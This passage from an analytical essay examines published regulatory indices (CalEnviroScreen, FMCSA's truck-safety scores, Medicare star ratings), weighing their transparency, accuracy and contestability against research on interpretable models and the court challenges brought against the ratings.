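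This index is unusually open for a published one. The technical report by OEHHA (2026) gives the formula and, under a separate heading, a rationale for it, which is the kind of documentation Selbst and Barocas ask for. A rationale can explain why officials made a choice, but readers also need to know how much the results depend on that choice.

To measure this, Huynh, Chin and colleagues reproduced the whole index from public data and then rebuilt it in other plausible ways (*Mitigating Allocative Tradeoffs and Harms in an Environmental Justice Data Tool*, 2024). Their preprint, *Potential for allocative harm in an environmental justice data tool* (2023), explains that they used version 4.0 of the index, which has 21 indicators for 8,035 tracts, and varied which health indicators it includes, how it puts the data on a common scale and how it combines them.

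Depending on these choices, 16.1 percent of all tracts could gain or lose the designation, about 1,300 tracts in a state that designates about 2,000. Switching from percentile ranks to z-scores (the number of standard deviations from the average) alone altered 5.3 percent of designations. The uncertainty was largest at the cut-off, the 75th percentile, where it matters most. A tract there could move by 44 percentile ranks between versions, compared with 18 for a tract at the 95th percentile. Some tracts in the bottom 5 percent would have qualified under a slightly different model.

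Huynh and colleagues estimated that the designation increased a tract's funding by 104 percent (95 percent confidence interval 62 to 145 percent), using the older version 3.0 and funding records from 2017 to 2021. The increase totaled $2.08 billion over four years for 2,007 tracts, or about $1 million each.

The choices that decide who gets this money can look purely technical, because a reader of the finished formula would see only a list of sensible indicators. The index measures residents' sensitivity by asthma, heart disease and low birth weight. Adding cancer or chronic kidney disease would be reasonable, since both are linked to pollution. But the additions would dilute the effect of low birth weight, which disproportionately affects Black infants, so tracts with large Black populations would lose designations. The index measures asthma by emergency room visits, which undercounts people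 who seldom go to an emergency room. When Huynh and colleagues used survey data on chronic lung disease instead, more tracts with many foreign-born residents qualified. By deliberately searching for partisan choices, they could tilt the model towards one US political party by up to 39 percent or away from it by up to 34 percent.

The 16.1 percent figure counts every tract whose designation changes under at least one alternative model, so it grows as the researchers add alternatives and would shrink if some of them proved worse than the official method. Huynh and colleagues think it is too low, because they did not try every reasonable model. The figure measures how much the designations depend on judgement, but it cannot measure how many are wrong, because there is no true ranking to compare them with.

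Defenders of published indices can reasonably reply that nobody could have done this study on a secret score. Huynh and colleagues make this point themselves when they contrast CalEnviroScreen with commercial algorithms that outsiders can test only by observing their outputs, and they thank the state agencies for making the work possible. Publication did help people see how far the rule rests on judgement. But the study took seven researchers with statistical training and a good deal of code, and a resident of one of the affected tracts could not have learned the same thing by reading the formula.

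In January 2026, OEHHA published a draft of version 5.0 that placed six tracts in San Francisco's Chinatown and Tenderloin neighbourhoods in the top 25 percent. In the final version, published in July, they had dropped out of that group. Officials told CalMatters that they had added more recent data and made minor corrections, for example to the figures for diesel exhaust and hazardous waste. They also pointed out that the index ranks tracts against each other and does not measure absolute burdens. A tract can therefore lose its place without any improvement in its air. Bay Area community groups objected that the new data made some neighbourhoods look less polluted although conditions there had not improved, and they feared losing state funding. Huynh criticised the index for omissions such as indoor air pollution, for which San Francisco has data but the state as a whole does not.

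In its *Responses to Major Comments on the CalEnviroScreen 5.0 Draft* (2026), OEHHA defends a general tool that works across very different regions and argues that this supports transparency and fairness. It says that changing the weights was not feasible for this version, and concedes that it did not design the tool for every funding decision. According to LAist, a Los Angeles news outlet, state scientists had earlier replied to the academic criticism in a published report, maintaining that their methods favour general use "without sacrificing accuracy". It is hard to know what accuracy means here, because the score does not correspond to anything observable.

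Huynh has since gone further in The Upstream Evidence Project's *2026 DAC Designation* (2026), a letter to CalEPA about how it defines a disadvantaged community (DAC). He and two colleagues argue that the score has no inherent meaning and should not be the sole basis for the designation. They would use thresholds on individual indicators, as a federal screening tool did under the previous administration. That tool counted a tract as disadvantaged if, for example, it was at or above the 90th percentile for wastewater discharge and the 65th for low income.

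A rule like this gives a resident a much better reason than a total does, because it identifies the problem and the kind of funding that would help. But a tract at the 89th percentile on every kind of pollution would fall just below the threshold and get nothing, although its combined burden might be worse than that of a tract with one severe problem. CalEnviroScreen is meant to identify such tracts. In 2026, CalEPA proposed a mixed rule covering tracts in the top 25 percent of the index, tracts in the top 5 percent for pollution alone, and some that had qualified under the previous version.

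Keeping tracts from an earlier version makes the designation less arbitrary. Huynh and colleagues calculated that accepting the tracts designated by either of two versions reduced the model's sensitivity by 40.7 percent, and that adding a third model raised the reduction to 71 percent while enlarging the list of tracts by only 10 percent. Agencies could also publish how uncertain the rankings are. The National Academies' *Constructing Valid Geospatial Tools for Environmental Justice* (2024) recommends that developers check the statistical robustness of every step and test the result with the communities concerned. The OECD runs simulations to test how much its government indices depend on the choice of weights. If California printed a range next to each tract's rank, residents of Chinatown could see that the cut-off falls in the middle of a wide range of uncertainty.

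### Experiments with readable models

Experiments can test whether people make better use of a model they can read. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports the best-known ones, four experiments with 3,800 people in total and hypotheses registered in advance.

In the first, 1,250 Americans recruited online estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side. Everyone saw the same apartments. Four groups had the help of a model, and a fifth had none. The model's predictions were the same for all four groups, and only its presentation differed. Two groups had a model that used two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and two had one that used eight. In each pair, one group saw how the model worked, for example that each bathroom added $350,000, and the other saw a black box. After ten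 practice apartments, the participants with a model went through twelve more. For each one, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves.

People who saw the workings of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions. This supports the premise in the narrow sense that a short visible rule let people reproduce scores. But they followed the model no more closely than people who had the eight-feature black box, although following it more closely would have made their estimates more accurate and they reported slightly more confidence in it, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale.

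The last two apartments tested whether people would notice the model's mistakes. Both had one bedroom, but one had two bathrooms and the other, which the researchers had invented, had three. The model overpriced both because it added $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. People who could see this rule nonetheless stayed closer to the inflated prediction for the invented apartment than people with a black-box model did, and they estimated the real apartment's price less accurately.

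The second experiment repeated the first with 750 people and prices close to the US median, and the results were nearly the same. In both, the people who saw all eight coefficients were the worst at guessing the model's predictions, worse even than people who saw no workings at all. CalEnviroScreen now has 23 indicators, so a reader who sees all of their weights is not in the same position as someone who sees a model with only two.

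The next two experiments suggest why this happened. In the third, 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who then saw its workings corrected its mistakes better than participants had in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, some participants also saw a note pointing out that an apartment had an unusual layout, and the gap between the visible model and the black box almost disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the visible numbers had probably overloaded people, who then overlooked what was odd about the apartment.

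These participants received a flat payment, so they had no stake in the result, and they knew nothing about the apartments beyond the eight features. They were more like an inspector deciding whether to trust a score than a restaurant owner with a bad rating. The owner knows the kitchen, has a reason to look for mistakes and, like the people in the third experiment, already has an opinion before seeing the score. The experiments are therefore a stronger warning about officials who rely on a readable index than about people who dispute one.

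*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) tested whether people are more willing to use a forecasting model when they can see its logic. Participants predicted the demand for bicycles with a transparent model or a black box, and some could adjust the model's predictions. The average error was 108.75 with the transparent model and 115.90 with the black box, a difference of about 6 percent that was not statistically significant. People who saw the model's logic did not necessarily choose it more often. The ability to adjust its predictions made people more likely to choose the model, which improved their results.

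Readability had a larger effect in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), a study of people who mark arousals, or brief awakenings, in sleep recordings. On a measure that penalises both missed arousals and false alarms, they scored on average 18 percent higher with transparent AI assistance than with opaque assistance. When they used the AI for quality control, the gain was about 30 percent. With this sample size, transparency brought no significant gain when the researchers compared only the total number of arousals. Participants also rated the transparent version one to two points higher for usefulness and ease of checking.

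The task may explain much of the difference from the apartment experiments. Someone checking a sleep recording can compare each mark with the signal underneath it, whereas the apartment buyers had little to check the model against besides its own numbers. If so, a published index will help its readers most when they can also see the record behind each point, such as the fridge temperature the inspector wrote down.

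## Accuracy: whether a simple index performs worse

The case for published rules depends on simple indices being nearly as accurate as complex ones, because an index that everyone can follow is a poor choice if it sends inspectors to the wrong firms. Rudin argues that simplicity usually reduces accuracy very little when the data are structured and the variables are meaningful, as violation counts and audit dates are.

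### Why a short model might be enough

Rudin's explanation is that records are limited and noisy, so many formulas may predict past cases about equally well. The larger this set of formulas, the more likely it is to contain one short enough to read.

The argument makes it likely that a good short formula exists, but someone still has to find it. That takes a search through data, like the one SLIM performs, and officials who write their points by hand do no such search. The best-known evidence for Rudin's view, the comparisons with COMPAS, dates from the 2010s. In 2026 Georgantas and Richiardi compared their boosted point tables with another method that also produces point tables, which gives little evidence of how such tables compare with a black-box model.

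*Simplicity Creates Inequity* (Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan, 2019) uses a formal model in which a simple rule gives the same score to cases that differ in some relevant way. It proves that for every such rule, some more complex rule is both more efficient and fairer to a disadvantaged group.

A made-up example shows how both can improve at once. Suppose a state wants to exempt the 100 safest of 220 factories from routine inspection. Its index is based only on whether a factory has a safety certificate, although recent staff training also matters.

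| Certificate | Recent training | Factories | Accident-free in a year | Small firms among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 50 | 95% | 10 |
| Yes | No | 50 | 75% | 10 |
| No | Yes | 40 | 85% | 28 |
| No | No | 80 | 55% | 56 |

The simple index exempts the 100 factories with certificates. On average, 85 of them have no accident, and 20 belong to small firms. If the state also considered training, it would exempt the 50 factories with both a certificate and training, the 40 with training only and ten of those with a certificate only. About 89 of these would have no accident, and 40 would belong to small firms. The simple index exempts fewer small firms' factories because many small firms train their staff but can't afford the certificate.

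Kleinberg and Mullainathan also proved that simplifying gives officials a reason to count membership of the disadvantaged group against a person, even if they would have had no such reason with the full information.

Rudin's view is compatible with this theorem, because the theorem assumes that the true accident rates are known, whereas a state has to estimate them. With one year of records on 40 trained factories and 50 certified ones, the estimated difference of 10 percentage points would have a standard error of about 8, so the state would rank the two groups the wrong way round in roughly one year in nine. An agency has to test whether extra detail improves accuracy, which depends on how much data there is and how much the detail matters. The theorem also doesn't establish the size of the loss, which could be four accidents in a hundred factories, as here, or too small to notice.

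### The truck-safety index and the rejected model

FMCSA has ranked trucking companies with its Safety Measurement System since December 2010. In 2015 Congress ordered a study of how accurately the system identifies dangerous companies and whether an alternative would do better. The National Academies panel that did the study found the existing method defensible but considered it a less principled version of an item response model. Both methods weight violations to estimate how safe a company is, but an item response model would use data to correct any wrong weights set by experts.

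The panel also expected that the model could account for differences between states and seasons, and for inspectors stopping some kinds of carrier more often than others. The panel recommended that FMCSA build the model and adopt it if it picked out carriers well.

FMCSA finished its study of the model in 2019 and announced in February 2023 that it would not use it. FMCSA gave five reasons:

1. The model was heavily biased towards flagging small carriers with few inspections and little exposure to crashes. When FMCSA added the size groups and minimum-data rules of the existing index, the results were similar to those of the index.
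2. For unsafe driving, the model did not adjust for the number of vehicles or the miles they drove, so it picked out carriers with much lower crash rates than the index did.
3. Most of the industry and the public could not understand it, while anyone can reproduce the index with simple arithmetic.
4. A carrier could not compute its own result, because the calculation needs the records of all carriers. It also could not see which violations had hurt it or how to improve.
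5. The model took four weeks to run, compared with two days for the index, which would make even small changes difficult.

Only the bias towards small carriers and the missing adjustment for miles bear on accuracy, and both may be partly consequences of how FMCSA set up the model. The National Academies panel had foreseen trouble with small carriers, but in the opposite direction. It advised against ranking carriers by their estimated scores alone, since an estimate based on three inspections may be far off. It proposed ranking them by the probability that they are truly among the worst, and illustrated the difference with five imaginary carriers, of which an agency wants to find the worst two:

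| Carrier | Estimated score (higher is worse) | Probability of being among the worst two |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 99% |
| 2 | 0.65 | 60% |
| 3 | 0.45 | 96% |
| 4 | 0.20 | 23% |
| 5 | −0.10 | 10% |

By score, the agency would investigate carriers 1 and 2. By probability it would investigate 1 and 3, because it knows carrier 3's score much more precisely. (The percentages are only illustrative. Exactly two carriers can be the worst two, so they ought to add up to 200 percent, and they add up to 288.)

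Under this ranking, small carriers would rarely look bad enough to investigate because their scores are the least certain. The panel pointed this out and preferred size groups if FMCSA wanted to catch small carriers. One would expect ranking by uncertain scores to produce a bias towards small carriers, but FMCSA's notice does not state whether the agency ranked carriers by score or by probability.

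The panel also described an extended model that could have helped assess unsafe driving by using the number of inspections a carrier gets per mile driven. This rate is itself a sign of how safely a carrier drives, because inspectors often stop trucks for speeding.

The remark about similar results is probably the most useful evidence in the notice. When FMCSA compared the two methods on the same basis, hundreds of weights estimated from millions of inspections identified much the same carriers as the experts' weights. That fits Rudin's argument that many models perform about equally well. The finding would be stronger if the notice gave a crash rate for the carriers that the rejected model would have flagged.

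The objection that carriers could not compute their own results depends on the panel's plan to re-estimate the whole model every month. Exam boards often avoid this problem by estimating the difficulty of each question in advance and holding it fixed while they score candidates. FMCSA could likewise have estimated the weights once a year and published them. A carrier could then have estimated its own safety score in a spreadsheet, and the monthly computation would have been much shorter. Few small carriers would have managed the calculation, though, so the complaint about complexity would have remained.

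### What FMCSA chose instead

Work on the model still helped FMCSA see where the old index was needlessly detailed. The number of violation codes had grown from about 650 to 959 in a decade, mostly through more specific descriptions of the same offences. An inspector who finds a brake that doesn't work can cite it under at least three codes, so two identical trucks could end up with different records. In 2023, FMCSA proposed combining the 959 codes, and 14 more that the index had not used, into 116 groups.

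Critics had long called the severity weights, which ran from 1 to 10, too subjective. FMCSA tried to improve them with regression and item response theory, and concluded that it hardly needed the weights. The new scheme gives a weight of 2 to violations serious enough for an inspector to take the truck or driver off the road, and to driving offences for which a driver can lose their licence. All other violations get a weight of 1. FMCSA explains that whether a violation occurred matters more than its exact weight, because badly run carriers have violations of every kind.

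Eight commenters, including the American Trucking Associations and several other trade groups, supported dropping the ten-point scale but worried that two levels would not separate minor violations from serious ones. One individual thought that the new weights would identify the carriers with the most violations, which are not necessarily the most dangerous.

FMCSA answered these objections about accuracy with a test, described in its *New Prioritization Methodology* (2022). The agency calculated what each carrier's percentiles would have been in September 2018, using the previous two years of records, and then counted the carriers' crashes over the next two years. Carriers that the old index would have prioritised for a warning letter, inspection or investigation had 7.08 crashes per 100 vehicles. Those that the new scheme would have prioritised had 7.77, or 10 percent more. The national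 rate was 5.00. The new scheme also prioritised 3 percent more carriers, so it did not raise the rate by shortening the list.

The gain reflects the whole package of changes, not just the new weights. FMCSA also regrouped the categories, raised the thresholds for driver fitness and hazardous materials, and stopped assigning percentiles in most categories to carriers without a violation in the past year. This last change removed 1,081 carriers, whose crash rate was 13 percent below the national average.

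The effect of the simpler weights is harder to determine. FMCSA tested three simplified scales, and the one it chose did best, with 6.95 crashes per 100 vehicles among prioritised carriers, slightly less than the old index's 7.08. If the two figures come from comparable runs, the simpler weights alone reduced accuracy slightly, and other changes more than made up for it. However, FMCSA reported in its 2023 notice that simpler weights identify carriers with higher crash rates, so the 6.95 may have had a different baseline. In either case the difference is small. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem implies that some more detailed scheme would do better than two weights, but FMCSA tried to find one with regression and item response theory and was not persuaded that the extra detail was worthwhile.

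The test has other limits. FMCSA appears to have used the same crashes to choose between scales and to measure the final result, which tends to overstate the chosen scale's performance. A single crash rate also doesn't show the trade-off between prioritising fewer, more dangerous carriers and covering more crashes. The new scheme splits vehicle maintenance into faults that a driver could see before setting off and faults that take a mechanic to find. Together, the two new categories prioritise 18 percent more carriers than the old one and cover 34 percent more crashes, but the crash rate of the prioritised carriers falls from 8.06 to 7.47 per 100 vehicles. FMCSA's figures imply that the added carriers had a rate of about 6.1, which is lower than that of the carriers already on the list but above the national average. Whether to add them therefore depends on how many investigators the agency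 has.

The National Academies panel also wanted to measure a carrier's safety culture, which is not quite the same as its crash rate. The panel's report treats violations as signs of that culture, just as a doctor's failure to screen older patients for fall risk is a sign of poor care. Crashes are too rare to reveal much about most carriers. The panel endorsed FMCSA's aim of preventing crashes rather than predicting them, and a model that estimates safety culture well might still predict crashes only moderately well. But culture cannot be observed, and an agency that must defend its choice of carriers in public will find it easier to point to crashes.

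### When accuracy makes an index harder to follow

One change in the new scheme made the index more complicated. The old index compares a carrier only with others that have a similar number of inspections. In the category for drivers' working hours, for example, carriers with 3 to 10 inspections form one group and those with 11 to 20 form the next.

FMCSA's 2023 notice gives the example of a carrier with 10 inspections, a raw measure of 1.51 and a percentile of 53. An eleventh inspection finds no violations, and the carrier's measure improves to 1.37. But the extra inspection also moves it into a group of carriers with more inspections, where 1.37 ranks much worse, and its percentile rises to 75. In the category for working hours, an ordinary freight company becomes a priority at 65, so a clean inspection could get a carrier investigated.

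The new scheme works out the median measure of each group and gives the carrier a weighted average of percentiles based on these medians. After the clean inspection, the same carrier would go from 67.4 to 67.0. Until the medians were recalculated, a carrier's percentile would change only if its own record changed. This is fairer and more predictable, but harder to do by hand than looking up a rank in a list. FedEx and a data company, SambaSafety, asked FMCSA to explain how it would work. The example carrier might also benefit less than FMCSA suggests, since its percentile would be above 65 both before and after the inspection.

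FMCSA also decided against adjusting scores for differences between states in how often they inspect trucks and what they cite. The American Trucking Associations complained that scores often reflect where a carrier operates, not how safely. FMCSA tested a model that allowed for these differences and found that it would not identify high-risk carriers any better. The agency also objected on policy grounds that an adjustment would discount the work of states that enforce strictly and so discourage them. Two equally safe carriers can still get different percentiles because they drive through different states. The crash test would not reveal this unfairness, because it measures only the average for the whole group.

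### Experts who disagreed

Of the seven commenters who discussed FMCSA's decision to drop the model, five supported it, including the main trade associations and the Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance, which represents inspectors. The Truck Safety Coalition wanted FMCSA to run the model alongside the index as an additional check. That would have kept a readable score for carriers and let the agency spot cases where it was misleading. FMCSA only referred to its earlier reasons in reply.

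In Transport Topics' *Transportation Experts Divided on FMCSA's Rejection of IRT*, three statisticians on the National Academies panel, Joel Greenhouse, Sharon-Lise Normand and Michael Cohen, called the changes to the index a positive step but regretted that it would still take no account of uncertainty in the data. They thought FMCSA had been wrong to do the modelling in-house, without people who had built such models before. FMCSA says in its notice that it hired experts in large-scale item response modelling and a standing committee of the National Academies to advise it. Both accounts could be true if the experts advised and the agency's own staff or usual contractors built the model.

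The panel members also pointed out that item response models work in equally complex settings in health care and education. The education example in their own report is less encouraging. School districts rated teachers with value-added models, which are closely related to item response models and estimate how much a teacher adds to pupils' test scores. Critics objected that the ratings could contain large errors and change from year to year, and the models gave teachers little idea of how to improve. Congress later dropped the federal rules that had pushed states towards such ratings.

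Steve Bryan, who had built an item response model of carriers at SambaSafety, told Transport Topics that the model worked. He thought FMCSA had given up on this kind of model because it could not explain the science to truckers, and pointed out that nobody explains to people how their IQ or credit score is calculated. The credit score comparison is weak, because US lenders have to give reasons when they reject an applicant. His criticism that FMCSA had addressed the complaints without finding a new scientific approach is stronger, because the agency did give a lot of weight to what carriers could understand.

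Other specialists accepted the decision. Brenda Lantz, who also served on the panel, understood the practical difficulties and was pleased that the work had led to improvements in the index. Sean Garney, a transport consultant, thought the model had a lot of potential but needed data FMCSA could not get. In *About item response theory models and how they work*, the statistician Nell Sedransk had answered "it depends" to the question of whether such a model is better, because the data are complex and trucking companies differ so much.

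FMCSA confirmed the simpler scheme in November 2024 but left the launch date to a later notice. The scheme appears not to be in force in late 2026. The agency's June 2026 methodology still has the seven old categories and the old groupings by number of inspections. FleetOwner's *Trucking rulemakings to watch in 2026* describes the overhaul as still in the pipeline and quotes Sue Lawless, a former chief safety officer of the agency, who wanted it to "pull the trigger on it this year". FMCSA had rejected the complex model partly because it would be slow to change, yet seven years after finishing its study of that model, the agency was still using an index that had done worse in its own test.

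### Hospital star ratings

Medicare went further than FMCSA because it replaced a complex model it was already using. Starting with the 2021 ratings, it used simple averages instead of latent variables, but it still used k-means clustering to set the boundaries between one and five stars.

Simple averages removed one source of instability, the loadings that could change every quarter and sometimes turned negative. Every measure in a group now has the same weight, so a better result can never lower the score. A hospital manager can now work out how much a lower infection rate would add to the group's score.

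The manager still can't be sure how the improvement would affect the stars. K-means places each hospital in the group whose average is closest to its own score, recalculates the averages, and repeats both steps until no hospital moves. Suppose five hospitals score 20, 30, 50, 60 and 70, and k-means divides them into two groups. The lower two average 25 and the upper three average 60. The boundary lies halfway between the two averages, at 42.5, so the hospital with 50 is in the better group. If the two best hospitals then improve to 90 and 100, the upper average rises to 80 and the boundary to 52.5. The hospital with 50 drops into the lower group, although its care is as good as before.

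Medicare's own test had already shown how much the clustering matters, because changing it, along with two smaller changes, more than quadrupled the number of five-star hospitals. Replacing the latent variables left the clustering in place, so total scores are now easier to predict, but the star ratings based on them are still hard to predict. Fixed cut-offs would solve this problem, as they do in the chemical-plant index, but someone would have to decide how good a five-star hospital must be and defend that decision.

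The simple averages also depend on complex measures. According to the National Academies, Medicare calculates outcomes such as deaths with hierarchical statistical models, which adjust for how ill patients were when they arrived. Without that adjustment, hospitals that take the sickest patients would look the worst. A hospital can average its scores by hand, but it can't calculate a risk-adjusted death rate from its own files because the model also needs data on other hospitals' patients. Medicare has made the last steps of the calculation easy to follow and kept the complex statistics where they improve accuracy most.

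It is impossible to tell from this case whether the simpler ratings are more or less accurate. FMCSA could check its index against later crashes. Medicare has no similar outcome to test against because its rating already includes deaths and readmissions, and any new rating that gave them more weight would automatically seem to predict them better. Agencies can measure how much accuracy, if any, they lose with a simpler formula by keeping one outcome out of the index or by testing against outcomes from later years, as FMCSA did.

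## Contestability: challenging a compliance rating

An index can be accurate on average and still wrong about one firm. FMCSA's test pooled the crashes of thousands of carriers, so its result doesn't help a haulier whose record includes another company's crash. Supporters of published rules reply that anyone who can see how a score was calculated can challenge it.

A score can help a business identify which entry to dispute. Suppose an inspector records 12°C for a fridge that was at 2°C. The owner can see from the city's scoring table that the fridge accounted for all 4 points, but the table cannot prove what the temperature was.

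### Contesting a score and improving it

An owner whose fridge really was at 12°C has recourse, because repairing it will improve the next score. If the reading was wrong, the owner has nothing to repair and needs a way to contest the score. A city that offered only recourse would treat both owners as if they needed to improve.

Recourse also does not help firms whose score depends on something they cannot change, like the chemical plant 900 metres from the nearest homes. Timing can make recourse useless too. Medicare calculates its 2026 ratings of private health plans during 2025, mostly from care and service the plans have already provided. A plan that improves after seeing a bad rating may earn a better one later, but that will not restore the bonus it lost for the disputed year.

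Diners are safer when a restaurant repairs its fridge, whereas a successful challenge to its rating changes only the score. The new score helps diners if the old one was wrong. But a firm can also win because the agency skipped a legal step, and then a fair score may be replaced by one that is too high.

Four kinds of complaint are possible against the kitchen index:

| What the owner disputes | Example | What the owner needs |
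|---|---|---|
| Input data | The inspector misread the thermometer | The inspection record and proof of the real temperature |
| Application of the rule | The city gave 4 points to a fridge at 7°C | The published table and the inspection record |
| Design of the index | Pests should not count double | Evidence from many kitchens and a reviewer who may change the weights |
| Legal authority | The council never let the department score staff training | A lawyer and a court |

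The published scoring table matters most when the city has misapplied it, because without the thresholds an owner wouldn't know that 7°C earns only 2 points. An owner disputing a misread thermometer mainly needs the recorded reading. Challenging the index's design or the city's authority to use it costs far more, and an official who can correct a temperature usually can't change the weights.

### Correcting a truck's inspection record

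In US trucking, carriers and drivers who think an inspection or crash record is wrong can ask for a review through DataQs, FMCSA's online system, and the states carry out the reviews. FMCSA tightened the requirements in April 2026, and all 50 states now meet them, according to FleetOwner's *FMCSA's DataQs revisions now implemented nationwide* (2026). A state must finish its initial review within 21 days and a final review within 45. If it refuses a correction, it must explain why in detail. Carriers have three years to challenge inspection data and five years to challenge crash data.

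The deadlines matter because a false violation harms the carrier while the request is pending. FMCSA's index uses two years of records, so a state that took six months to remove an error would leave the carrier with a wrong percentile for a quarter of that period, and investigators might visit in the meantime. The three-year window lets a carrier dispute an old mistake for as long as it counts toward the index.

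Giving reasons for a denial helps a carrier decide whether to continue its challenge. If the state answers only "denied", the carrier can't tell whether its photograph was unclear or the reviewer believed the officer. If the state gives a reason, the carrier knows what to answer in the final review. Proof may still be hard to find, because the inspection took place at the roadside and a mechanic may have replaced the part since then.

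The state is well placed to check the officer's notes, but it is judging its own inspectors' work. A deadline makes it answer sooner but does not make it more willing to admit a mistake.

DataQs is cheap enough for a firm with ten trucks to use, but it can correct only a carrier's record, not how the index is calculated. A carrier cited for a faulty brake it never had can ask the state to delete the violation. If the brake was faulty but the carrier thinks FMCSA gives brakes too much weight, it has to raise this when the agency consults on its method, as several trade associations did in 2023.

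### How a half star becomes a lawsuit

Medicare Advantage ratings have drawn much more expensive challenges. Kimberly's *Rule 28(j) supplemental authority in Humana v. HHS* (2026), which Humana's lawyer sent to an appeals court, includes an opinion by Judge Lisa Godbey Wood of the federal court for southern Georgia that describes the system. CMS scores each plan on up to 45 measures, such as the share of women who have had a mammogram. It converts each result to one to five stars and rounds the weighted average to the nearest half star.

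The rating affects a plan's income in two ways. Each plan bids the amount for which it will cover an average patient. If the bid is below a benchmark set by CMS, the plan gets part of the difference as a rebate. The rebate is 50 percent of the difference for plans below 3.5 stars, 65 percent for those with 3.5 or 4, and 70 percent for those with 4.5 or more. Plans with at least four stars also bid against a higher benchmark.

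A plan with 3.5 stars that bid $900 a month against a benchmark of $1,000 would receive a rebate of 65 percent of the difference, or $65 per member per month. If a rise to four stars increased the benchmark to $1,050, the same bid would earn 65 percent of $150, or $97.50. With 150,000 members, the extra half star would be worth $58.5 million a year, enough to fund a substantial legal challenge to the rating.

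Plans can inspect their data and preliminary results and raise objections in two preview periods before CMS publishes the ratings. They can later appeal certain decisions, but a regulation excludes appeals against "the methodology for calculating the star ratings", as SCAN Health Plan's *First Amended Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) notes. SCAN, a Californian insurer, is suing CMS and has an interest in stressing this exclusion. Still, the effect resembles that of DataQs, in that the agency reviews data and leaves arguments about the method to the courts.

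### Errors in applying the rule

UnitedHealthcare won its case over a single telephone call. CMS tests plans' call centres by having people ring them. In the disputed call, the tester never asked the required introductory question, but CMS counted the call anyway. In November 2024 a federal court in Texas found this arbitrary because CMS had ignored its own guidelines, according to the law firm Groom Law Group.

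One failed call can affect a plan's rating because stars are assigned by threshold. If CMS made 60 calls and a plan needed 99 percent for five stars on that measure, a single failure would leave it at 98.3 percent. The lost star would lower the plan's weighted average, which might already be close to a rounding boundary.

SCAN and another insurer, Elevance, disputed a CMS calculation that affected every insurer it rated. CMS had limited how far its cut points, the thresholds between one star and the next, could move in a year. For the 2024 ratings, it also began to discard extreme results before setting the cut points, Healthcare Dive reported. The insurers objected to how CMS combined the two changes. It recalculated the previous year's cut points as if it had already discarded extreme results, then applied the limit to those figures instead of the cut points it had actually used.

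Suppose plans had needed 70 percent for four stars on some measure, and the cap limited increases to 5 points. The new cut point could then be at most 75 percent. But if the recalculation raised the old cut point to 76 percent, the new one could be as high as 81, and a plan at 77 percent could lose a star despite the cap.

SCAN Health Plan's Medicare Advantage rating fell from 4.5 stars to 3.5, which its chief executive said cost $250 million in bonuses. A judge held that "the only reasonable interpretation" of the regulations required a different calculation (Fierce Healthcare, *Judge sides with SCAN Health Plan in dispute with CMS*). After a second judge ruled for Elevance on the same point, CMS recalculated the ratings of every contract (Becker's, *Lawsuits over Medicare Advantage star ratings pile up*).

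The Medicare litigation is the best evidence that a compliance rating is easier to challenge when its method is published in detail. SCAN worked out what the published regulation should have produced and showed a court that CMS had not followed it. Plans that had not sued also benefited. If CMS had promised only to use a suitable statistical method, SCAN would have had much less basis for its challenge.

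Humana, by contrast, lost its case. It had failed three test calls that checked whether its call centres could provide an interpreter, and it objected that CMS did not let its staff call back after the line dropped. It sued while its appeal to CMS was still pending. CMS took about six months to reject the appeal, and in July 2025 Judge Reed O'Connor dismissed the suit as premature, Healthcare Dive reported. Humana had wanted a ruling the previous December, in time to prepare its bids for 2026.

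Humana sued again and lost on the merits in October 2025, when O'Connor found the ban on callbacks lawful. Humana had asked the court to reject the rule itself, whereas UnitedHealthcare had shown that CMS broke a rule. Healthcare Dive reported analysts' estimates that the lower ratings could cost Humana more than $1 billion in revenue.

Alignment Healthcare challenged both the data and the method behind its CMS star ratings in one lawsuit. In June 2025 a judge agreed that CMS had wrongly counted two patients' appeals against one of the company's plans and ordered a new score, which raised an Arizona contract from 3.5 stars to 4. The same judge rejected the company's challenge to the method for discarding outliers, Healthcare Dive reported. Alignment appealed the parts it had lost, including its challenge to how CMS surveyed members, and lost again in July 2026, according to *Alignment loses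 2025 star ratings appeal against CMS* in Becker's.

### Clover and the power to use a measure

Clover, an insurer with about 150,000 members, objected to the measures themselves. It first complained to CMS during 2025 about three measures of whether patients take their medicine. CMS replied that it could not change measures in the year it was collecting the data. Clover repeated its objections during the preview periods and, in September, asked CMS to recalculate its rating without the disputed measures. CMS said this was outside the scope of the preview. It published a rating of 3.5 stars in October, and Clover sued in November.

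A year earlier, Clover had issued a press release celebrating its four stars and its "exceptional performance" on measures that included medication adherence, according to CMS's *Defendants' Cross-Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). When it later did worse, it argued that 20 of the 45 measures were unlawful. A company can use a published scorecard to find out which indicators hurt it and look for legal objections to those. This is a legitimate use of the courts, but such suits cannot be relied on to identify the worst measures in an index.

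Judge Wood decided the case on 27 May 2026. The statute requires a rating "based on" data that plans collect in their quality improvement programmes, which in practice means one set of clinical performance measures and two surveys of patients. Ten of the disputed measures used other sources, such as prescription records or CMS's own calls to call centres. CMS argued that "based on" allowed additional sources and that about four fifths of the rating for medical coverage, by weight, came from the approved ones. The judge held that Congress had meant only the approved sources.

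CMS had previously won on this question in a federal court in Washington. Crowell & Moring's *Clover Insurance v. HHS* (2026) explains that Wood declined to follow that ruling because the earlier judge had deferred to the agency's reading of the law. The Supreme Court ended that practice in 2024. The formula was public both times, so transparency cannot explain the different result.

Wood set aside ten other measures for a separate reason. Medicare law requires the government to publish a draft and invite comments before it adopts any policy that changes a legal standard governing payment for services. CMS had set out the details of these measures in annual technical notes without following that procedure. It argued that the ratings did not govern payment, and that consulting on every measure would be unworkable. The judge answered that the ratings determine the size of the rebate, and that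 only Congress could relax the requirement.

The opinion does not find any of the 20 measures inaccurate or unfair. It also rejects one of Clover's broader claims, that the requirement to keep to the types of survey data collected in 2003 barred CMS from revising the questions. CMS may update the wording as long as the subject stays the same.

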